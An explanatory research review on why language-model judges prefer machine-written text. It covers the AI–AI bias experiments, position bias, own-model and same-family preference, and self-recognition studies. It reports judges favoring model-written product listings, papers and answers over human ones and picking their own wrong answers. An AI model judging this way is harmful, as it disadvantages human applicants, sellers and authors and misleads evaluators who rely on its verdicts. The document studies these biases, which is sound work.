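# Why language models favor machine-written text: perplexity, familiarity and learned style

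## What has been observed, and the terms needed to explain it

People increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge text as well as write it. Developers use them to grade the answers of other models, and employers use them to sort job applications. Given one text by a person and one by a language model on the same subject, they tend to choose the model's, and do so more often than human readers. The reason for this preference is less settled.

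*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the best-known demonstration. Its design comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which economists send employers identical applications under different names and compare the responses. Here the researchers varied the prose instead of the name. They collected 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, and had five language models each write their own description of every item. The same five models then chose between the human description and a machine-written one. They saw each pair twice, once in each order, without being told who had written which description.

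The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers tried to give them the same facts that the human writers had. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For abstracts, the models received the paper without its abstract, along with a word limit, because without one they wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries were the least closely matched because the models received only a title and a year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

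The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The table shows the share of choices that went to the item with the machine-written description, averaged over the five models, next to the share for human raters who saw the same kind of pair.

| Items | Writer of the machine text | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
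| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models chose the machine text more often than people did in five of the six rows. The two rates are practically equal in the other row, which covers films described by GPT-3.5. The models' rates are averages, but the individual models agreed at least on GPT-4's product listings. Żatuchin (2026) re-analyzed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that each of the five models chose those listings between 77% and 95% of the time.

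### Why only the excess over human choices counts as bias

People also mostly preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones. So a model that picks the machine text 78% of the time may simply be picking the better text, since GPT-4 may well write a clearer abstract than the average scientist.

Laurito and colleagues deal with this by counting as bias only the amount by which the models' rate exceeds the human rate. They reason that any real merit in the prose should also sway human readers who don't know who wrote it. The human rate is then a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference can be explained by merit. That leaves 17 percentage points unexplained for GPT-4's abstracts and 53 for its product listings.

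This assumes that people notice every merit that a model notices. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who see something in a listing that people miss, but considered this unlikely. It was also more cautious than the later version about abstracts, calling the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for a reason that still holds. An abstract is a sample of how its authors write, so a judge can fairly infer something about the paper from its style, whereas the style of a product listing is almost no guide to the product.

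They suggest that a halo effect explains the excess. In people, this is the tendency to let one pleasing trait influence judgments of unrelated ones, as when an interviewer assumes a good-looking candidate is competent. On this account, a model that reads machine prose judges whatever the prose describes more favorably. This fits the task, since the prompts were about goods and only the writing varied systematically. But it is an interpretation, and the experiment doesn't test it against alternatives. The researchers also allow that the models may instead be reacting against traces of class, ethnicity or nationality that are present in human prose but not in machine prose.

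The human side of the comparison is weak. It rests on 13 research assistants recruited through an online job board, with six working on each set of items. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there is no human rate for the descriptions by Llama, Mixtral and Qwen. Each set of judgments also reflects the tastes of only six people, however many pairs they judged. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary.

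The human and model percentages were also calculated differently. Human raters could say they had no preference, and the 2024 version gives the raw counts. Of 279 judgments on GPT-4's abstracts, 167 favored the machine text, 88 favored the human text and 24 favored neither. The published 60% includes those 24 in the total, whereas the researchers excluded unclear answers when calculating the models' percentages. Excluding the 24 would raise the share of human judgments favoring machine text to about 65%. On GPT-4's products, the same correction raises it only from 28% to 30%, which barely changes a gap of more than fifty points. The product result looks solid for these models and these listings. The gaps for abstracts and films are small enough that another half-dozen raters could shrink them considerably or widen them.

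### How position bias hides a preference

Judges also show position bias, a habit of picking the first text, or the second, regardless of content. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this bias could not favor either author on balance, but it could still dilute the result. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 20% of cases decides by content and picks the machine text nine times out of ten. The machine text comes first in half of all trials, so it gets 40 percentage points from position bias (half of 80%) and 18 from choices by content (90% of 20%). The experimenter therefore measures a preference of 58%, although the judge prefers the machine text 90% of the time when it decides by content.

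If the judge makes a share *s* of its choices by position and prefers the machine text at a rate *q* in the rest, the observed rate is *s*/2 + (1 − *s*)*q*. As *s* grows, the observed rate approaches 50%, whatever *q* is.

Some of the models showed a strong bias. On GPT-4's texts, Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film equally often. Qwen leaned the other way on abstracts, picking the first only 40% of the time. In the runs for which the public data record positions, Żatuchin found that order alone determined the choice for 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The models' rates in the table are all above 50%, so position bias has more likely lowered than raised them.

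### A published objection and the reply

The journal later printed a letter by the computer scientist Zekai Yu, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025). Yu pointed out that the models were never told who had written a text, so what looks like favoritism toward a group may be only a response to "superficial stylistic regularities". Yu also doubted that the human and machine texts were equal in quality. Amateur writing can seem less polished even when its substance is just as good, so a fairer test would include texts by experts. And if developers train models to imitate effective communication, a preference for such writing may reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

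In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended the human texts, noting that e-commerce sellers often hire professionals to write their listings and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They argued that effectiveness depends on the intended reader. If the writing is meant for people, the human raters already provide the test, and the models' choices differ from theirs. If it is meant for other models, machine prose may be more effective, but that is the risk the study set out to examine. On the question of identity, they conceded that one can equally describe the models as reacting to an "AI style", with a halo effect carrying that reaction over to the goods. They still regard this as a fault in reasoning, because the model treats the style of a description as evidence about the thing described.

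The reply is more convincing about the quality of the product listings. Human raters rejected GPT-4's listings by roughly two to one, so readers did not value whatever polish those listings had. It is plausible that professionals wrote the 109 human-written listings, but nobody checked. Yu's point about style still holds, and it matters for the rest of this report. The experiment shows that something in machine-written text affects the judges' choices, but not whether the judges detect a machine author or only respond to features that machine authors share. Both sides asked for larger and more varied groups of human raters and for research into the causes.

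### Whether newer models do the same

All five models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old. Żatuchin, whose survey of related work runs to September 2026, cites no rerun of the three experiments on later models. However, some related tests use newer models and also include human readers.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review. They took 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had DeepSeek models write competing papers on the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed them all. In head-to-head comparisons, the machine-written papers scored higher 66% of the time and the human papers 26%, with the rest tied. The machine-written papers did better even though, to save time and cost, the writing system had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The pattern held when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5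 Flash-Lite reviewed the papers. Human annotators, shown 15 of the pairs, preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%. But those pairs had the widest score gaps in the machine paper's favor, so they probably exaggerate how far people and models disagree over the whole set.

The study with the most recent models as writers is *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). It compared 100 short stories from an online writing forum with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Human raters, who did not know who wrote each story, scored them on eleven qualities. They rated the machine stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, with no clear difference on the other nine. A language model that scored the same stories rated the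 machine ones higher on all eleven. It gave every machine story the highest possible score for originality and overall creativity, which makes the size of its preference hard to measure. The study used only one model as a judge, an open-source one, and the two sets of stories answered different writing prompts.

Model judges also differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them for bias about formatting, again counting a preference as bias only if human readers did not share it. On 30 pairs of answers, four of five judges preferred the version with markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type) by 17 to 40 points more than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was within three points of the human readers. The test was small and concerned layout rather than authorship, but it is a reason not to assume that all language models have the same preferences to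 the same degree.

Together, these results make it likely that models newer than those of 2023 and 2024 still favor machine-written text, but they do not show whether the preference has become stronger or weaker.

### How a language model comes to have a taste

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "she put the kettle on the", the token "stove" might get 60%, "table" 5% and "moon" almost nothing. To generate text, the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

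The same calculation also works on existing text. We can run a finished paragraph through the model and look up the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number that measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Tutone and colleagues explain that a perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A text with low perplexity is easy for that model to predict, but a different model may give the same text a different perplexity.

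A base model is a model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever it receives, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes imitation and preference training. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The resulting model has a recognizable assistant style, meaning that certain wording, structure and tone recur in its answers.

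In this field, a judge is a language model asked to score texts or choose between them, and the writer is the model or person that produced the text. When a judge recommends the second product, it is predicting tokens as it always does, not using a separate faculty for judging, and everything in its training affects those predictions. All five models that Laurito and colleagues tested had gone through post-training, so we can't tell from their choices alone which stage of training the preference came from.

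A judge might have three separate preferences. General machine-text preference is a tendency to favor text by any language model over human text more strongly than human judges do. The experiment measured this preference. Own-model preference, which the literature calls self-preference, is an extra preference for text generated by the same model as the judge. Same-family preference is an extra preference for text by other models from the judge's vendor or lineage.

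Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The first is self-recognition, meaning that a model acting as a judge can tell its own output from other text and favors what it recognizes. The second is that the judge treats text with low perplexity, which it can predict easily, as good text. The third is that human raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, give higher scores to assistant-like prose, and the assistant learns this preference in training. The fourth is that post-training teaches a model one style of writing, and the model then judges other people's writing by that style.

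The explanations differ in whether they can account for a preference for text from other vendors' models. Self-recognition alone can't explain why Llama preferred a product listing written by GPT-4. Perplexity can explain it only if one company's model predicts another company's prose better than it predicts human prose. The two explanations based on post-training can explain it only if rival companies, each with its own raters and data, have ended up rewarding or teaching much the same style.

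## Preference for a model's own text, its family's text and any model's text

Research on model judges often conflates the three preferences. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists "LLM narcissism" among the ways automatic evaluation can go wrong. The paper defines it as a preference for text from the judge's own model, then describes it as a preference for text from the same model family. Its example, GPT-4 favoring systems built on GPT-4, fits both descriptions. GPT-4 would also favor those systems if every judge, from any company, favored GPT-4's prose.

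Which remedies can work depends on which of these preferences a model has. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. That would deal with own-model and same-family preference, but not with a general preference for machine-written text. In hiring, applicants gain by having any chatbot rewrite their résumés if the screening model favors all machine-written text, but they have to guess which model the employer uses if it favors only its own writing.

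### Separating the three with a table of writers and judges

Suppose models A, B and C each describe the same products, and each then judges all three sets of descriptions against descriptions by people. The results fill a nine-cell table, where each cell shows how often the judge picked the machine-written description over the human one.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
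| A | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, each model judges its own text. At first sight only A prefers its own. Judge B chooses A's text more often than its own (0.80 against 0.76), and judge C chooses its own text less often than either of the others. But all three judges like A's text best, apart from any loyalty, and judge C is less inclined than the others to choose machine text at all. To see whether a model favors itself, we have to take both of these facts into account:

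cell = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium (on the diagonal only)

A model's writer effect is how much more or less often judges in general choose its text. Its judge effect is how much more or less often it chooses machine text as a judge, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium is the extra preference that remains in the diagonal cells, where a model judges its own text, after accounting for both effects.

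The example fits the formula exactly. The average before any premium is 0.70. The writer effects are +0.10 for A, 0 for B and −0.10 for C, the judge effects are +0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the premium is 0.06. Judge C's share for its own text is 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.61, and would be 0.55 without the premium. So C favors its own text by as much as A does, although it picks that text less often than A's or B's.

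If the table is complete, a quicker way to find the premium is to subtract the average of the six off-diagonal cells, 0.70, from the average of the diagonal cells, 0.76, which gives 0.06. Writer and judge effects cancel because every writer and every judge appears once on the diagonal and twice off it.

Same-family preference is represented by a second premium, added to cells where the writer and judge are different models from the same company. If A and B were from the same company, this premium would raise the two cells where one judges the other. Those cells are 0.80 and 0.75, exactly what the writer and judge effects predict, so this example contains no same-family preference.

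A general preference for machine text raises the rates across the whole table, and measuring it requires human readers for comparison. Suppose people chose A's text 60% of the time, B's 50% and C's 40%, while the models, with the own-model premium excluded, chose them 80%, 70% and 60% of the time on average. The general preference would then be 20 percentage points, more than three times the own-model premium.

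### The own-model premium in the best-known experiment

Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and as judges, so their results form a five-by-five table of writers and judges for each of three categories: products, abstracts and films. Żatuchin rebuilt the three tables from the counts in the original study's public code repository, which cover 21,828 valid choices.

For products, the models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and one another's 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all three kinds of item, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In only four of the 15 sets of machine text (five writers, three kinds of item), the model that chose the text most often was the one that wrote it, compared with about three expected by chance.

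To test whether luck could account for the 1.9-point premium, Żatuchin shuffled the labels that match each judge with the writer that is the same model. Five judges can be matched with five writers in 120 ways. If own authorship matters, the true matching should give a larger premium than nearly all the others. But 17 of the 120 matchings, including the true one, gave a premium at least as large as the one observed (p = 0.14). To check whether the test could detect a real premium, Żatuchin also simulated tables with a known premium built in. The pooled test detected a 5-point premium in 97% of the simulations, but it becomes unreliable below about 3.4 points, so a small premium remains possible.

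Position bias could have hidden a larger preference for a model's own text. When Llama 3.1 judged its own product descriptions, presentation order determined the result for 72% of the items, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions, which made it appear to disfavor its own text. Among the items it decided the same way in both orders, its own text instead had a premium of 1.9 points. Mixtral appeared to favor its own product descriptions, but that preference vanished when Żatuchin removed the items decided by order. The public data allow this comparison for only four sets of text, but in those four, position bias explains the unusual results for models judging their own text and doesn't hide a consistent premium.

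Only two models in the data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, come from the same vendor. They chose each other's texts about 2 points less often than expected from the writer and judge effects (p = 0.72). This is no evidence of same-family preference, but two cells per table are far too few to rule it out.

The re-analysis is a preprint by a single author, Żatuchin, who declares a commercial interest. He runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and whether models share one taste bears on that business. Anyone can recompute his figures from the public counts, which reduces this concern. The result does depend on the choice of method. A regression that treats each of the thousands of choices as separate evidence finds a highly significant premium, almost all of it from the films. Żatuchin rejects that analysis because the cells differ from one another by far more than random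 sampling would produce. Repeated runs support him. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose the machine text 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the published one. Treating each cell as one piece of evidence is sounder when cells vary that much. However, the film premium is the largest of the three, and the film table had only a 42% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points. The evidence against an own-model premium is therefore good for products and abstracts but weak for films.

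Even the upper end of the interval is much smaller than the general preference, which was 53 points for GPT-4's product listings. A seller who wanted one of these judges to choose their listing would have done nearly as well using another company's model to write it.

### When a model reads back its own beliefs

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a larger preference for machine-written text. It tested how models answer a question when given two passages that disagree, one retrieved from Wikipedia by a search system and the other written by a language model in response to the question. The researchers kept only questions for which one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. In the cases relevant here, the Wikipedia passage was right, so a reliable model would always have followed it.

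GPT-4 answered fewer than one in five of these questions correctly when it had both its own passage and the one from Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues then also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on each other's passages. All four models favored machine-written passages, whichever model had produced them, and all but the smaller Llama 2 favored their own most strongly.

Their score runs from −1, where the reader always follows Wikipedia, to 1, where it always follows the machine passage. When Żatuchin fitted the same statistical model to this four-by-four table, readers averaged 0.595 on their own passages and 0.447 on other models' passages, a premium of +0.148. Converted to shares, readers followed their own wrong passages about 80% of the time and other models' wrong passages about 72% of the time, a premium of 7.4 percentage points before rounding. The true matching of readers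 to writers gave the largest premium of the 24 possible matchings, so p = 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest value a table of this size can produce.

This may not be a preference for the model's own prose, because a model that writes a background passage from memory also puts its own beliefs into it. If it wrongly remembers who composed an opera, the passage names the wrong composer, and the model agrees with that name when it later reads the passage. The table therefore can't separate a preference for text the model wrote from a preference for text that matches its beliefs. A product listing based on a supplied list of features leaves much less room for the model's own beliefs.

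Tan and colleagues argue that agreement with the models' prior knowledge is not a key factor, because models kept a significant preference for machine-written passages even when those passages contradicted it. They attribute the preference to the machine passages being more similar to the questions and being complete, whereas the search system had cut Wikipedia's text into blocks of about a hundred words. These differences plausibly explain why models prefer machine passages in general, but not why a model prefers its own passages to another model's, which are also complete and written to fit the question.

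Two other features of the table weaken the case that models favor their own text over their family's. The researchers gave each pair of writer and reader its own set of questions, chosen because that pair produced conflicting answers on them, so some of the difference between cells may come from the questions. The four models also belong to just two families, and Żatuchin found that readers favored passages by the other model in their family almost as much as their own. The average score was 0.555 within a family and 0.393 across families. With so few models, the family effect is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.17), but the scores fit a preference for the family's text about as well as a preference for the model's own.

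The point about beliefs may also apply to the film summaries in Laurito and colleagues' study, because the models had to write them from memory. The models' extra preference for their own text was also largest for films. This doesn't prove that shared memories caused the preference, but it is what we would expect if they did.

### When a judge favors its own answer because it is right

A model acting as a judge can prefer its own answer because that answer is better. If it solves a mathematics problem that a weaker model gets wrong, an impartial judge would also choose its answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preference is justified in this way, using problems with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their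 own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

Most of the preference was justified. When the largest Qwen judge chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. The figure was 95% for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, and the two judges' figures on facts and code ranged from 81% to 89%. But when Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on facts.

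Both findings can hold because strong models are seldom wrong. For example, a judge's own answer might be the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, with the other answer correct in the remaining 10. If the judge chooses its own answer in all of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10, then 90 of its 98 choices for itself are right, about 92%, even though it has chosen its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

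A model can choose its own wrong answer without preferring its own text. If it made a mistake in solving a problem, it may well repeat the mistake when checking the solution. These shared errors raise the scores on the diagonal, where each model judges its own answers. A writer effect can't account for them because it measures only how good a model's answers are on average, not which items the judge and writer both get wrong. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before judging, which suggests that some of the preference came from insufficient checking.

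Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They too began with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, but they then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one by another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad on a difficult question will often choose the bad one, whoever wrote it. Only the extra probability it gives to its own bad answers, compared with the replacements, counts as own-model preference.

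They applied the comparison to four earlier studies. On average, 89.6% of the preference those studies had measured also appeared when the bad answer came from another model, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers about 41%, so if anything it favored the other models' answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also judged other models' inferior summaries more leniently than their own.

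The remaining self-preference is mostly in the larger models. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers to factual questions a probability of 62%, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B the difference was 23 points. These figures rest on only 50 and 58 questions, since large models make few mistakes on this test. Shared beliefs could also explain these differences, because another model's wrong answer may be wrong in a different way. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and report similar results, though with more statistical uncertainty. Shared beliefs are therefore less likely to explain all of the remaining preference. They could not confirm that step-by-step reasoning reliably corrects it. Reasoning helped some judges, but Qwen models tended to favor themselves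 more afterward.

### Twenty judges that disagree about themselves

The judges in the work above are mostly models from 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, including later ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking. All twenty answered the same 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Most of these requests have no answer key, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

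Each of the twenty models then judged pairs of equally good answers, one of them its own. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge chose a given answer when other models had written both.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
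|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. The twenty differences average less than two points. An average premium near zero, like the one in Laurito and colleagues' data, could therefore hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Żatuchin also cites hiring research in which own-model preference varied between models and was strongest in a few leading ones.

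The size of these differences calls for some caution, because the baseline measures how firmly a judge chooses between two other models' answers, whichever it prefers, and not how much other judges like that judge's own answers. If LongCat's style appealed to all twenty judges in a way that the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini don't capture, LongCat would often choose its own answers and appear biased, just as judge A does in the three-by-three example if one looks only at its own column. Likewise, Claude may have written in a way that all these judges, including itself, found less attractive. The equal scores reduce this problem but can't remove it. When three human experts sorted answers chosen because they were hard to separate, they agreed with the scores about which were equally good in 79.8% of cases. To attribute a difference to authorship, one would also need to know how the other nineteen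 judges treated the same answers.

### Preference for relatives

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 194 requests from four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

All the answers were machine-written, so a vote for one family was always a vote against another. Each judge's support therefore averages 50% over the four families, and there is no judge effect to remove. Comparing different judges on the same answers removes the writer effect. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, with a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as half a vote. The other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%, so Qwen's same-family lift was 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6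 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average for the four families was 6.7.

The more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, would have been misleading because it correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. By that measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest of the four, appears strongly biased at 16 points, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, appears unbiased at −0.4.

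Quality could still affect the judges' choices in subtler ways, so Awuni and colleagues asked human annotators to compare some of the answers without knowing who had written them. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the lift. The judges did find their own family's answers more predictable, giving each token about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the same-family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61%. They caution that this is a correlation. A shared cause in training could make same-family text both easier to predict and more attractive.

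The lift may also include some preference for a model's own text. Awuni and colleagues write that no judge scored its own output, but they do not report which of the two model sizes in each family wrote the answers. Both sizes judged the same answers in different runs, so some models may have judged their own text. Judges also reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Those cases count as ties, so the true lift may be larger than 6.7 points.

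According to Żatuchin's summary, *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) also found a same-family preference when nine judges scored clinical answers by five models, with physicians' ratings as the reference. Judges favored answers by sibling models by 6.6 points among the GPT models and 11.5 points among Google's Gemma models. Together with the figures from Awuni and colleagues, these results put the same-family effect at roughly 3 to 12 points in the families tested.

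Effects of that size are compatible with Laurito and colleagues' slightly negative result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which rests on a single pair of models. A family effect matters less when a judge compares machine text with human text, because the general preference for machine text can be many times larger. When both texts come from language models, the general preference favors both, and a family effect of a few points can decide the winner. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel was related to one of the competing models, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across all four families.

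## Self-recognition as a cause of preference

The most intuitive explanation of own-model preference is that a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge can tell its own text from text by others.
2. A judge gives more credit to text that it identifies as its own.
3. So a judge scores its own text higher than equally good text by others.

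A model's recognition of its own text can be explicit or implicit. It is explicit if the model answers correctly when asked "Did you write this?" It is implicit if the model internally processes its own text differently and this raises the score, even though the model can't say who wrote the text. Explicit recognition is easy to test, but implicit recognition is much harder to identify because other things could produce the same behavior. For example, a judge that scores short sentences highly and also writes them will favor its own text, but it would also favor short sentences by anyone else. Implicit recognition is a separate explanation only if the judge responds to authorship itself, and not just to qualities it would reward in any text.

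### Training judges to recognize themselves

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the main test of the argument. The figures here come from the April 2024 preprint; the paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 wrote their own summaries of these articles. The researchers then gave each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the one it preferred.

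GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. The paper reports that the other two models also beat 50%, but they were close to chance. Most of its results are given as the average probability that a model assigned to its own summary, where 0.5 is chance. On recognition, GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. When shown only one summary at a time, GPT-4 very rarely identified any as its own, even those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify every summary as their own.

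To test whether better recognition leads to stronger preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples, to pick their own summary from a pair. They used 500 of the articles for training and the other 500 for testing. According to the paper, both models then recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Llama 2's detailed results look weaker, with average scores between 0.45 and 0.79 after training. These scores measure confidence, not accuracy, so they don't flatly contradict the 90% figure, but GPT-3.5 provides the clearer evidence.

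The table shows GPT-3.5's scores before and after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (trained on XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
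| The longer summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The more readable summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

As GPT-3.5 got better at recognizing its own summaries, its preference for them rose almost linearly, even on the dataset it had not trained on.

### Whether recognition causes the preference

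Any fine-tuning might change what a model prefers, so Panickssery and colleagues included the tasks in the last three rows, which have nothing to do with authorship. The resulting models still fall on the same line. The researchers take this as evidence that the link between recognition and preference is not a side effect of one kind of training. They also considered the reverse explanation, that training might have improved a model's summaries and the model then picked them out because they were better. But excluding some runs that ruined the summaries, the judges slightly preferred the ones written before fine-tuning.

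The control tasks also allow a reading less favorable to the causal claim. After learning to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference. Both scores are far below chance, so the model was consistently choosing the other summary on both questions. The simplest explanation is that it kept choosing by length whatever the question was, and that its own summaries were usually shorter. This is plausible because every prompt shows an article and two summaries and asks for the answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. Recognition and preference would then rise and fall together without either causing the other.

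The Llama 2 results are another reason for caution. Before fine-tuning, the model could barely tell its own XSUM summaries from others, scoring 0.51. Yet the more confident it was that it had written its own summary in a pair, the more strongly it tended to prefer that summary, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). Accurate recognition can't explain this. Either the model preferred whatever it wrongly took for its own, or its answers about authorship and preference came from the same underlying judgment.

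In another test, which required no training, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it was following the label more than the text. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, however, both models' scores fell by only 0.05 or 0.06, and Llama 2's did not fall on either dataset. A label can evidently override the text for some judges on some material, but this tests only the second premise, because a judge given the label doesn't need to recognize its own writing.

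Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence. They write that confirming the causal claim would require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist.

### Judges that claim the best answer

Three months later, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) challenged the first premise. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with a method based on the security questions banks use to verify customers' identities. Each model wrote questions meant to help it tell its own answers from other models'. All ten models answered these questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that revealed a model's name or maker. Each model then tried to identify its own answer in a set of two, three or five.

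No model could consistently recognize its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically picking Claude's answers as its own. Other weak models also picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the ten models ranked one another in roughly the same order. That order stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer a model preferred instead of which it had written. They conclude that a model asked to find its own answer tends to pick the one it considers best.

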